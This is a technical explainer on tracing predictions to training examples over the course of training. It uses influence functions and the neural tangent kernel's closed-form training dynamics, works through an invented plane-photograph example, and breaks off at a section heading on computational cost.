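# Tracking training-example influence over time with the linear dynamics of very wide neural networks

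## What does it mean for a training example to drive a prediction?

Training data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour to the training examples that produced it. An attribution method takes one prediction, for instance that a photograph shows a plane, and scores each training example for its contribution to it. Scores can be positive or negative, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) describes the task as apportioning credit and blame. Engineers use the scores to debug models and clean up datasets, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists compensating data rights holders as another use.

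Many methods give each training example a single score for its influence on the finished model. But training a neural network takes thousands of small updates, and an example that strongly moves a prediction in the first hundred may barely move it in the last hundred. For an infinitely wide network trained with squared-error loss, a fairly short formula gives the prediction at any moment of training, and we can use it to compute exactly which examples matter at that moment. The formula is only approximate for networks of ordinary width.

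### Training, loss and residuals

In supervised training, the data are $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, the answer the model should give. If the task is to tell planes from cars, the input is a list of pixel values and the label might be $+1$ for a plane and $-1$ for a car. The model is a function $f(x;\theta)$ whose output counts as "plane" if positive and "car" if negative. Its parameters $\theta$ are adjustable numbers. In a neural network, these are the connection weights, often millions of them.

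A loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The loss used here is half the sum of squared errors:

$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\bigr)^2 .$$

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moving the parameters a short distance the opposite way. The distance depends on a step size $\eta$. In the simplest version, every step uses all the training examples.

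An example's residual is its label minus the model's current prediction for it, $r_i=y_i-f(x_i;\theta)$. With squared error, example $i$'s contribution to a training step is proportional to $r_i$, so an example that the model gets badly wrong changes the parameters much more than one it already fits. If all outputs start at zero, each residual starts equal to the label and usually shrinks during training, at a speed that differs between examples.

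### Similarity between inputs

Updating a model on one training example also changes its output on other inputs. The size of the change depends on how similar the other input is to the training example, and a kernel is a function $k(x,x')$ that measures this similarity. The radial basis function kernel, a common choice, depends only on the distance between inputs. It equals 1 for two identical photographs and falls towards 0 as their pixels diverge. For a given training set, $K$ is the $n\times n$ matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and $k(x)$ is the list of kernel values between a test input $x$ and each training input.

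A model that is linear in its parameters shows where kernels come into training. Let $f(x;\theta)=\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is some fixed list of features of the input. A gradient step on example $i$ adds $\eta\, r_i\,\phi(x_i)$ to the parameters. The prediction at a test input $x$ then changes by

$$\eta\; r_i\;\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x_i)=\eta\; r_i\;k(x,x_i),$$

because the inner product of two feature lists is itself a kernel. So the push that an example gives to a prediction is the product of a similarity and a residual (and the step size, which is the same for all examples). A close match to the test photograph gives no push once the model has fitted it, and neither does a badly fitted example with no resemblance to the test photograph. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but they have a similarity measure that plays the same role, the neural tangent kernel, which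 is the inner product of the network's output gradients at two inputs.

### The counterfactual question

Researchers usually define a training example's influence as the difference between the model's prediction and what it would have predicted without that example. To measure this directly, one can delete the example, train again, and compare the predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd trace this leave-one-out comparison to work on linear regression by the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, and note that scoring a whole training set of $n$ examples this way takes $n+1$ training runs, or 5,001 runs for 5,000 photographs. Random initial weights and random data order make the influence even harder to measure, because the predictions from two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect of one example.

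Statisticians developed a less computationally demanding approach before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) studied what is essentially the derivative of an estimate with respect to the data behind it. The simplest case is the average of a list of numbers. If one number $z$ gets slightly more weight, the average moves in proportion to $z$ minus the average, so a single extreme value can move it any distance. A single extreme value can't do this to the median. Hampel wanted to know which estimates are robust in this sense. Early applications were small; one study by Cook and Weisberg in 1980 had 24 data points and 10 parameters.

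Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, carried the method over to modern machine learning. Their derivation is short, and one line of it matters for everything about timing. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training set (an average in place of a sum only rescales the result). Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise $R$. Now give example $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ and ask where the minimum moves. At a minimum the gradient vanishes, so the new minimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ satisfies

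$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0 .$$

For small $\varepsilon$ one can replace $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)$ by $\nabla R(\hat\theta)+H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero, because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum to begin with. What remains gives $\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Deleting the example amounts to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, and the chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a change in the loss on a test example:

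$$\text{test loss without } i-\text{test loss with } i\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

This is the Hessian-based influence function. A positive value means that the example helped, because removing it would raise the test loss. Koh and Liang instead state the effect of adding weight to the example, which has the opposite sign. The right-hand gradient describes the training example's pull on the parameters, and the left-hand gradient describes how sensitive the test loss is to the parameters. The inverse Hessian between them accounts for the rest of the training data by giving more weight to directions in which the loss on the other examples has little curvature.

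Which training examples count as close to a test image depends on the model. Koh and Liang used the formula to compare two classifiers on photographs of dogs and fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine (an older type of classifier) with a radial basis function kernel. Its influential images were the ones close to the test image in raw pixels. Among these, fish mostly helped it recognise a fish and dogs mostly hurt. The other was Inception, a neural network, with only its top layer retrained. Its influential images depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful images for recognising a fish were photographs of dogs.

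### Why the formula applies only at the end

The derivation drops $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ because it is zero at a minimum. At step 100 of a long training run, this gradient is not zero, and it moves the parameters on to step 101. The formula also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction around $\hat\theta$, since otherwise $H$ may have no inverse or may have negative eigenvalues. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate both conditions even when training stops. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the estimates can be poor at that point too for networks with little regularisation (a penalty on large parameters).

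A researcher can still save the parameters at step 100, add a damping term so that the matrix has an inverse, and compute a number. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum this number approximates, up to a constant shared by all examples, the result of changing the example's weight now and taking a single corrective jump from the current parameters. That leaves the example's part in the first 100 steps unchanged. Their test on an unconverged network has the same limitation. Predicted and actual changes in loss correlated at 0.86, but they measured the actual changes by deleting each example and continuing training from the existing parameters. They did not compare the formula with a network that had never seen the example.

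*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison and identified the sources of the mismatch. Most of it arose because the two sides of the comparison measure different things. For example, restarting training from the current parameters differs from training from scratch. Very little came from calculation errors. According to the paper, the formula estimates fairly accurately how a network would change if one deleted an example while trying to keep the network's predictions close to its current ones. That may well be enough for finding mislabelled data, but it can't explain how a prediction developed during training, because the formula contains nothing about how the parameters reached their current values.

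Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) show in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* that if the same example occurs twice in a training sequence, once early and once late, the Hessian-based formula gives both copies the same score. They focus on large language models, which often see each example only once, so "when" means the step at which the example came up. If every example takes part in every step, "when" means the stretch of training during which the example was moving the prediction. Methods that follow the sequence of updates can address either sense, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, call them the research frontier of the field.

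### One photograph at step 100 and at step 5,000

An invented example, small enough to work out exactly, shows what an influence score that doesn't specify a time in training leaves out. The training set has 51 photographs of planes, all labelled $+1$, and no cars, which keeps the arithmetic short. Fifty show planes in daylight and are so alike that the kernel value between any two is 1. The other shows a plane at dusk, and its kernel value with each daylight photograph is 0.3. The test photograph shows a plane in late-afternoon light and has a kernel value of 0.8 with each daylight photograph and 0.5 with the dusk one. Outputs start at zero, kernel values stay fixed, and the step size is 0.00005.

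The model classifies the test photograph correctly both times. Its output is 0.18 at step 100 and 0.84 at step 5,000, and both are positive. The pushes behind the two outputs look like this:

| | Each daylight photograph | The dusk photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the test photograph | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Residual at step 100 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Similarity × residual at step 100 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
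| Residual at step 5,000 | −0.003 | 0.55 |
| Similarity × residual at step 5,000 | −0.003 | 0.28 |

At step 100, each daylight photograph pushes the prediction harder than the dusk photograph does. By step 5,000, the daylight photographs' pushes are nearly zero, and the dusk photograph supplies almost all the remaining movement. This happens because an update for one daylight photograph also reduces the residuals of the other forty-nine, so the model fits the whole group early. Those updates do little to reduce the dusk photograph's residual. The order also reverses when the pushes are added up from the start of training. At step 100, the total is 0.0035 for each daylight photograph and 0.0024 for the dusk photograph. At step 5,000, it is 0.015 for each daylight photograph and 0.081 for the dusk photograph. Which example is most influential here therefore depends on the training step.

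Something similar happens with real photographs. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, trained wide networks on 5,000 images of cars and planes and found that the most influential training image for a given test image generally changed during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, suggest that an example's effect can even reverse, so an example that helps a model learn "dog" early in training can later hurt its ability to tell a poodle from a terrier.

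### Share, removal and reweighting

Researchers use three families of measures for an example's influence at a given training step. Share measures divide the prediction, or its change at that step, into contributions from each training example that sum to the total. Removal measures compare the prediction at that step with the one the model would have made at the same step if it had trained without the example from the start. Reweighting measures give the rate at which the prediction at that step changes as the example's weight in the loss is varied slightly.

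A photograph's share in the output can differ widely from the effect of leaving it out. At step 5,000 in the invented case, each daylight photograph has a share of 0.015 in the output of 0.84. But leaving one of them out from the start changes that output by less than 0.0001, because forty-nine near-copies remain. Leaving out the dusk photograph lowers the output by about 0.045, a little over half of that photograph's share.

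## Why can the training of a very wide network be written as one formula?

The arithmetic for the plane photographs relied on kernel values that never changed. A neural network's kernel depends on its parameters, which change during training. But the wider the network, the less its kernel changes, and at infinite width it stays constant. The equation for the prediction is then linear and has an exact solution.

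### From parameters to predictions

It is easier to work with gradient flow than with separate training steps. Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps, so that training time $t$ is continuous. The parameters move with a velocity equal to minus the gradient of the loss. For half the sum of squared errors, with residuals $r_i(t)=y_i-f_t(x_i)$, this velocity is

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=-\nabla L(\theta_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(t)\,\nabla f(x_i;\theta_t),$$

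where every gradient is taken with respect to the parameters. The prediction $f_t(x)$ at a test input changes only because the parameters do, so the chain rule gives its rate of change:

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_t(x,x_i)\,r_i(t),\qquad k_t(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_t).$$

The function $k_t$ is the neural tangent kernel at time $t$. In vector form, with $f_t(X)$ for the list of predictions on the training inputs, the equation is

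$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=k_t(x)^{\top}\bigl(y-f_t(X)\bigr).$$

This is the same product of similarity and residual as in the linear model. It is exact at any width, as long as the output has a gradient. But it is hard to solve, because $k_t$ depends on all the parameters at time $t$, which depend on the random initial weights and all the training up to then. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, call the equation intractable in general for this reason.

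### Why the kernel stops moving

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that it stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. A rough count on a small architecture shows why. Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{h=1}^{m}c_h\,\sigma(w_h\cdot x).$$

Each neuron $h$ has a vector of input weights $w_h$, which starts out random, and an output weight $c_h$ of $+1$ or $-1$, which stays fixed. The activation function $\sigma$ makes the network nonlinear. The gradient of the output with respect to $w_h$ is $c_h\,\sigma'(w_h\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$, and since $c_h^2=1$, the kernel is

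$$k(x,x')=\frac1m\sum_{h=1}^{m}\sigma'(w_h\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_h\cdot x')\;x\cdot x'.$$

The initial kernel is an average over $m$ random neurons. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches a fixed value as $m$ grows, so two very wide networks with different random weights start with nearly the same kernel.

After the network has trained for a while, each $w_h$ has moved a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, because the gradient for each neuron carries a factor $1/\sqrt m$. The output carries another factor $1/\sqrt m$, so the movement of one neuron changes the output by about $1/m$. Gradient descent moves all $m$ neurons in directions that reduce the error, so these small changes add up to a change that does not shrink as $m$ grows. For example, making the network four times as wide halves the distance that each weight vector travels, while the output changes as much as before. The kernel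 is an average over neurons, so if each term changes by about $1/\sqrt m$, the kernel changes by no more than that.

The ReLU activation, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, needs a slightly different count because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A small movement of $w_h$ flips the slope only for the few neurons whose $w_h\cdot x$ was already near zero. The share of neurons that flip is again of order $1/\sqrt m$.

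The count is incomplete when training runs indefinitely, because the argument becomes circular. The weights stay near their starting point only if the residuals shrink fast enough, which requires the kernel to stay near its initial value, which in turn requires the weights to stay near their starting point. Proofs avoid this circularity by supposing that the kernel leaves a small neighbourhood of its initial value and considering the first moment it does. The residuals shrink exponentially until then, so the weights can't have moved far enough to push the kernel out, which is a contradiction. Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, wrote out the whole argument for two-layer networks with a smooth activation in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. The theorem guarantees the result only for extremely wide networks, with more than $10^{15}$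 neurons for 16 training examples.

Jacot and colleagues let the layers grow one after another and trained by gradient flow. Lee and colleagues proved a version in which all hidden layers grow together and training takes ordinary discrete steps. They also described what happens to the parameters. A very wide network behaves throughout training like its own first-order approximation around the initial weights,

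$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This approximation is the linear model from before, with the initial gradient $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ as its list of features. It is linear in the parameters but nonlinear in the input, so it can fit complicated patterns. However, it can't change its features in response to the data.

The result also requires scaling the sum by $1/\sqrt m$. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the fixed kernel as a theorem about a particular limit and does not claim that all useful networks behave this way. We call this situation, which is exact at infinite width, the fixed-kernel regime.

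### What the kernel looks like

For the two-layer ReLU network, the average over neurons has a simple value. The slope of ReLU is 1 when $w\cdot x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so the kernel is $x\cdot x'$ times the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Suppose both inputs have length 1 and meet at an angle $\alpha=\arccos(x\cdot x')$. Only the part of $w$ in the plane of the two inputs matters, and its direction is equally likely to be anything. The directions that activate the neuron on one input fill a half-circle, and the half-circles for the two inputs overlap in an arc of $\pi-\alpha$ out of $2\pi$. Hence

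$$k(x,x')=\frac{x\cdot x'\,\bigl(\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x')\bigr)}{2\pi}.$$

An input's kernel value with itself is $1/2$. Two inputs at 60 degrees have $x\cdot x'=0.5$, and the neuron is active on both with probability $1/3$, so their kernel value is $1/6$. Perpendicular inputs have a kernel value of 0, so a training step on one doesn't affect the prediction for the other. Zhang and Zhang use this kernel for their photographs of cars and planes, after scaling each image to length 1.

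The formula assumes that only the first layer trains. If the output weights also train, the kernel gains a second term, the average product of the two activations. From the ReLU integrals that Lee and colleagues give, an input's kernel value with itself then rises to 1, and the value at 60 degrees rises to about 0.47. The second photograph's similarity relative to the maximum rises from 0.33 to 0.47, although the pixels are the same. So the kernel depends on the architecture and the choice of trainable parameters as well as the data.

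Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel of a deeper network one layer at a time. For each added layer, they multiply the kernel of the shallower network by the average product of the activation slopes, then add the average product of the activations. The first term comes from training the lower layers and the second from training the last layer.

The kernel also depends on the learning rates. Most software leaves out the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and starts from smaller random weights instead. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) points out that in this setup, a single learning rate small enough for the wide layers leaves the first layer and the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) effectively untrained at infinite width. The first layer and the biases then contribute nothing to the kernel unless each layer has its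 own suitable learning rate.

### Solving the equation

With the kernel fixed, the subscript on $k_t$ can go. Start with the training inputs. There the equation says that the vector of residuals shrinks at a rate set by $K$:

$$\frac{dr(t)}{dt}=-K\,r(t),\qquad r(0)=y,$$

because all outputs start at zero. With a single training example, $K$ is just a number and the solution is $r(t)=e^{-Kt}y$. The same expression solves the equation for many examples if the exponential of a matrix means the usual power series, $\exp(-Kt)=I-Kt+\tfrac12(Kt)^2-\dots$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

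The prediction at a test input is the sum of all the pushes up to time $t$. The kernel values are constant, so they come out of the integral:

$$f_t(x)=k(x)^{\top}a(t),\qquad a(t)=\int_0^t r(s)\,ds=K^{-1}\bigl(I-\exp(-Kt)\bigr)\,y.$$

The entry $a_i(t)$ is the weight of example $i$, its residual added up over training so far. Putting the two parts together gives the closed form:

$$\boxed{\,f_t(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\bigl(I-\exp(-Kt)\bigr)\,y\,}$$

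At $t=0$, the bracket and the prediction are both zero. As $t$ grows, the exponential goes to zero and the prediction approaches $k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}y$, which is ordinary kernel regression and fits every training label exactly. The prediction is linear in the labels at every $t$, with each label multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the inputs and on $t$ but not on any label.

Given the kernel matrix, the formula gives the prediction at step 100 without training the network or computing the 99 steps before it. Most of the computation is decomposing or inverting an $n\times n$ matrix, and this work grows with the cube of the number of training examples, $n$. It is manageable for five thousand photographs but much harder for millions.

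The closed form contains $K^{-1}$, which exists only if no eigenvalue of $K$ is zero. Jacot and colleagues show that $K$ meets this condition when the inputs are distinct and of equal length, the network has at least one hidden layer, and its activation isn't a polynomial. In the invented example, the fifty daylight photographs are exact duplicates, so their rows in $K$ are identical and $K$ has no inverse. In such cases, the integral $\int_0^t\exp(-Ks)\,ds$, which is finite for any $K$, can replace $K^{-1}(I-\exp(-Kt))$.

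### Eigenmodes

A matrix exponential is hard to picture, but it simplifies in the right coordinates. $K$ is symmetric, so it has $n$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of length 1, with $Kv_j=\mu_jv_j$. None of the eigenvalues $\mu_j$ is negative. Each eigenvector is a list of $n$ numbers, one per training example, and describes a pattern across the training set. These patterns are the eigenmodes. Multiplying by $K$ only rescales an eigenmode, so the part of the residual that lies along $v_j$ evolves independently of the rest and decays as $e^{-\mu_jt}$. By time $t$ the network has learned a fraction $1-e^{-\mu_jt}$ of that part of the labels. The closed form becomes a sum:

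$$f_t(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(1-e^{-\mu_jt}\bigr)\,\frac{\bigl(k(x)\cdot v_j\bigr)\bigl(v_j\cdot y\bigr)}{\mu_j}.$$

For $\mu_j=0$, the limit of the term as $\mu_j$ approaches zero takes its place.

In the invented example, only two of the 51 eigenmodes matter. One consists almost entirely of the fifty daylight photographs moving together and has an eigenvalue of 50.1. The other is mostly the dusk photograph, with small opposite entries for the daylight ones, and has an eigenvalue of 0.91. The remaining 49 have eigenvalue zero and describe differences among the daylight photographs. They play no part because those photographs all have the same label.

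| | Daylight mode | Dusk mode |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 50.1 | 0.91 |
| Fraction learned at step 100 | 22% | 0.5% |
| Fraction learned at step 5,000 | over 99.99% | 20% |
| Steps until half learned | about 280 | about 15,300 |
| Contribution to the test output at step 5,000 | 0.805 | 0.040 |
| Contribution at the end of training | 0.805 | 0.195 |

The contributions at step 5,000 add up to the output of 0.84 found earlier. The fifty near-copies make the daylight mode about fifty times as fast as one photograph alone would be. An eigenmode usually involves many examples, so its eigenvalue isn't the learning speed of any one of them. Differences in speed between modes can still change which examples matter most during training.

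Jacot and colleagues derive the same decomposition and use it to motivate early stopping, which means ending training before the model fits the labels completely. If the useful patterns lie mainly in the fast modes and the noise in the slow ones, a network that stops early has learned much of the useful patterns and little of the noise. Whether this condition holds for a dataset depends on its labels, since the kernel matrix contains no information about which pattern is noise.

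### A random starting output

The derivation took the initial output to be zero, but a randomly initialised network usually starts somewhere else. For the two-layer ReLU network above, with standard normal input weights and an input of length 1, the initial output has a standard deviation of about 0.7. That's large next to labels of $+1$ and $-1$. The equation is the same, only with initial residuals of $y-f_0(X)$, and its solution is

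$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\bigl(I-\exp(-Kt)\bigr)\bigl(y-f_0(X)\bigr).$$

Training completely corrects the network's random initial output on the training inputs, but on a test input it does so only to the extent that the kernel transfers the correction from the training inputs. Two infinitely wide networks with different random initial weights therefore end up with different predictions. Lee and colleagues show that these predictions follow a normal distribution at each moment of training, and that its mean is the closed-form prediction for a network whose initial output is zero. In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) argues that the average over initialisations is more fundamental than any single initialisation, because there is no reason to prefer one random draw over another.

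The network's output can also be made to start at or near zero. Zhu creates each hidden neuron twice and gives the copies output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, so their outputs cancel exactly. The kernel keeps its usual form because it contains only squares of the output weights. Zhang and Zhang multiply the initial input weights by 0.01, which shrinks the initial output by the same factor. This doesn't affect the kernel, because the slope of ReLU depends on the direction of $w$, not its length.

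Setting the last layer to zero at the start changes the kernel that the network follows, although it seems simpler. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues explain that the gradients of all the earlier layers are then initially zero. At infinite width those layers never train, so the kernel is the one for training the last layer alone.

### Adding a regulariser

Fitting every label exactly is a bad idea if some labels are wrong. A regulariser discourages this by adding a penalty to the loss, here $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, which grows as the parameters move away from their initial values. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty adds $-\lambda(\theta_t-\theta_0)$ to the velocity of the parameters. In the fixed-kernel regime, the inner product of $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ with $\theta_t-\theta_0$ is just the change in the prediction since the start, so with a zero start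 the equation becomes

$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=k(x)^{\top}\bigl(y-f_t(X)\bigr)-\lambda f_t(x).$$

It is still linear, and its solution has the same shape as before:

$$f_t(x)=k(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\Bigl(I-\exp\bigl(-(K+\lambda I)t\bigr)\Bigr)\,y.$$

On the training inputs, each eigenmode now approaches its final level at the faster rate $\mu_j+\lambda$, but that level is only a fraction $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)$ of the labels' component in that mode. With $\lambda=1$, the network in the invented example would eventually learn 98% of the daylight mode and 48% of the dusk mode. The regulariser therefore limits learning most in the slow modes, much as early stopping does. The matrix $K+\lambda I$ is also always invertible, even when the training set contains duplicates.

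For large $t$ the formula gives $k(x)^{\top}(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$, known as kernel ridge regression. Zhang and Zhang proved that a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network ends training close to this predictor. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues showed that wide regularised networks with any number of layers stay close to their linear approximations throughout training. Earlier proofs relied on the training error falling to zero, which a regulariser prevents, so the new proof instead shows that the gradient of the whole regularised loss shrinks exponentially.

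The formula with $K+\lambda I$ applies only if the penalty measures distance from the initial weights. Ordinary weight decay, which is far more common, measures distance from zero and gradually erases the initial weights that the kernel depends on. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues cite a result by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient flow with ordinary weight decay eventually outputs zero for every input.

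### Training time and training steps

Actual training happens in steps. If the learning rate (the step size) is $\eta$, then $s$ steps correspond to a training time of $t=\eta s$. In the invented example, $\eta$ was 0.00005, so step 5,000 falls at $t=0.25$.

The correspondence is approximate, but the exact version is just as simple. One full step multiplies the residuals by $I-\eta K$, so after $s$ steps

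$$r_s=(I-\eta K)^s\,y,\qquad f_s(x)=k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}\bigl(I-(I-\eta K)^s\bigr)\,y.$$

For discrete steps, the power $(I-\eta K)^s$ replaces the exponential, and $K+\lambda I$ again replaces $K$ if there is a regulariser. Lee and colleagues give the replacement as $1-(1-\eta K)^s$, which is a slip, since that expression is zero before the first step when it should be one. For small steps, the power and the exponential are nearly equal. After 100 steps in the invented example, the unlearned part of the daylight mode is 0.7782 by the exact power formula and 0.7784 by the exponential.

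Larger steps behave differently. Each step multiplies the residual in mode $j$ by $1-\eta\mu_j$. If $\eta\mu_j$ is between 1 and 2, this number is negative, and the network overshoots on every step but still converges. Above 2 the residual grows with each step and training diverges. Full-batch gradient descent is therefore stable only if

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\mu_{\max}+\lambda},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K$. The invented example has no regulariser, so its limit is 0.04, about 800 times the step size used. At a step size of 0.05, the error in the daylight mode would grow by half with every step. The fastest mode thus limits the step size for all the others, and a slow mode may need a great many steps. For their proof without a regulariser, Lee and colleagues use a slightly stricter threshold, $2/(\mu_{\min}+\mu_{\max})$.

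The meaning of $t$ also depends on how the loss is written, which makes published formulas easy to misread. Zhang and Zhang state their training loss as half the sum of squared errors plus the regulariser, but their formula for tracking influence during training has no regulariser and uses $\exp(-\tfrac{2t}{n}K)$ in place of $\exp(-Kt)$. That exponent corresponds to the mean of the squared errors, $\tfrac1n\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, whose gradient is $2/n$ times that of the half-sum. They don't comment on the switch. Using the mean instead of the half-sum only rescales time, so the same predictions appear in the same order. With 5,000 training images, $t=2{,}500$ in their tracking formula is $t=1$ in the notation used here.

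Whether the loss is a half-sum or a mean matters when matching the formula to actual training runs. Zhang and Zhang trained their networks for 5,000 full-batch steps at a learning rate of 0.001, which makes $t=5$. They chose that number of steps so that the loss would converge. Under the mean loss, an eigenmode would need an eigenvalue of about 347 to be even half learned by then. The eigenvalues of their kernel matrix add up to 2,500 (5,000 diagonal entries of $1/2$), so at most seven modes could be at least half learned. Presumably the networks trained on the half-sum loss, which is the loss the paper defines.

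Other papers have different factors in the exponent. Jacot and colleagues average half the squared error, which gives an exponent of $-Kt/n$. Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, define the loss as a mean of squared errors but leave the factor $2/n$ out of the exponent.

### Cross-entropy loss

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, the output passes through the function $p=1/(1+e^{-f})$, which turns it into a probability of class 1, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The chain rule works as before, and Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, write out an equation equivalent to

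$$\frac{df_t(x)}{dt}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_t(x,x_i)\bigl(y_i-p_i(t)\bigr).$$

The residual is now the label minus the predicted probability $p_i$. Because $p_i$ is a nonlinear function of the output, the equation is no longer linear even with a fixed kernel. The eigenmodes affect one another, and the prediction is no longer a weighted sum of the labels with weights independent of the labels. Lee and colleagues report that they have no closed form for this case, so they compute the outputs' path with a standard numerical solver in many small time steps. One can still find the prediction at step 5,000 without training a network, but only by computing the path up to that step.

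Cross-entropy also makes it harder for the kernel to stay fixed. Squared error is minimized at a finite output, but cross-entropy with a label of 1 keeps falling as the output grows, because the predicted probability never quite reaches 1. With a single training example whose kernel value with itself is 1, the output satisfies $f+e^{f}=1+t$. It is about 4.6 at $t=100$ and 9.2 at $t=10{,}000$, and it grows without limit. The weights have to keep moving away from their initial values to produce these larger outputs. Yu and colleagues proved that for any finite width, the kernel eventually departs from its infinite-width value if such training continues long enough. The fixed-kernel description can still hold over a limited training time if the network is wide enough for that time.

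Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to keep the kernel nearly constant throughout training. One is to use the regulariser that penalises distance from the initial weights. The other is to use labels that give every class some positive probability, for example 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, so that the best output is finite. The equation is still nonlinear with either method, so the path has to be computed with a numerical solver. Many researchers avoid this problem by training classifiers with squared error, as Zhang and Zhang do.

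## How can a prediction at a given moment be divided among the training examples?

The closed form multiplies two lists of $n$ numbers, the kernel values $k(x)$ and the example weights $a(t)$. It is therefore already a sum with one term per training example:

$$f_t(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_i(x)\,a_i(t),$$

where $k_i(x)$ is short for $k(x,x_i)$ and $a_i(t)$ is the example's residual added up over training so far. The kernel value depends on the test input but stays the same throughout training. The weight changes during training but is the same for every test input.

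### Instantaneous influence and accumulated share

An example's instantaneous influence on a prediction is $k_i(x)\,r_i(t)$, the rate at which the example is moving the prediction at time $t$. Its accumulated share is $k_i(x)\,a_i(t)$, the total amount it has moved the prediction so far. The instantaneous influences of all examples add up to the prediction's rate of change, and their accumulated shares add up to the prediction.

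Both quantities can be negative. A car with the label $-1$ that resembles the test photograph usually has a negative share in the output. A share can also shrink, as it does for the daylight photographs in the invented example:

| Accumulated share | Step 100 | Step 2,200 | Step 5,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each daylight photograph | 0.0035 | 0.0156 | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |
| All fifty daylight photographs | 0.177 | 0.781 | 0.764 | 0.615 |
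| The dusk photograph | 0.0024 | 0.039 | 0.081 | 0.385 |
| Output for the test photograph | 0.179 | 0.820 | 0.845 | 1.000 |

From about step 2,200 on, the updates for the dusk photograph keep the outputs for the daylight photographs slightly above 1. The daylight residuals are therefore negative, and the share of the fifty daylight photographs falls by about a fifth by the end. The shares differ from the contributions of the eigenmodes, which end at 0.805 and 0.195, because each mode involves both kinds of photograph.

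*Neural Tangent Kernel for Explaining NNs*, an informal research note, suggests ranking training examples by their instantaneous influence at saved snapshots of a network to find the images responsible for a misclassification. Only the kernel factor is constant at infinite width, though the note describes the whole product as constant.

If the network's initial output isn't zero, the sum gains a term $f_0(x)$ that belongs to no example. A regulariser changes the weights in a more interesting way. They then follow

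$$\frac{da_i(t)}{dt}=r_i(t)-\lambda\,a_i(t),$$

so old pushes fade at rate $\lambda$ and recent ones count for more. At the end of training the two terms balance, and each weight equals the example's remaining residual divided by $\lambda$. Without a regulariser the final residuals are all zero, and the weights depend entirely on the residuals during training.

### What the calculation costs

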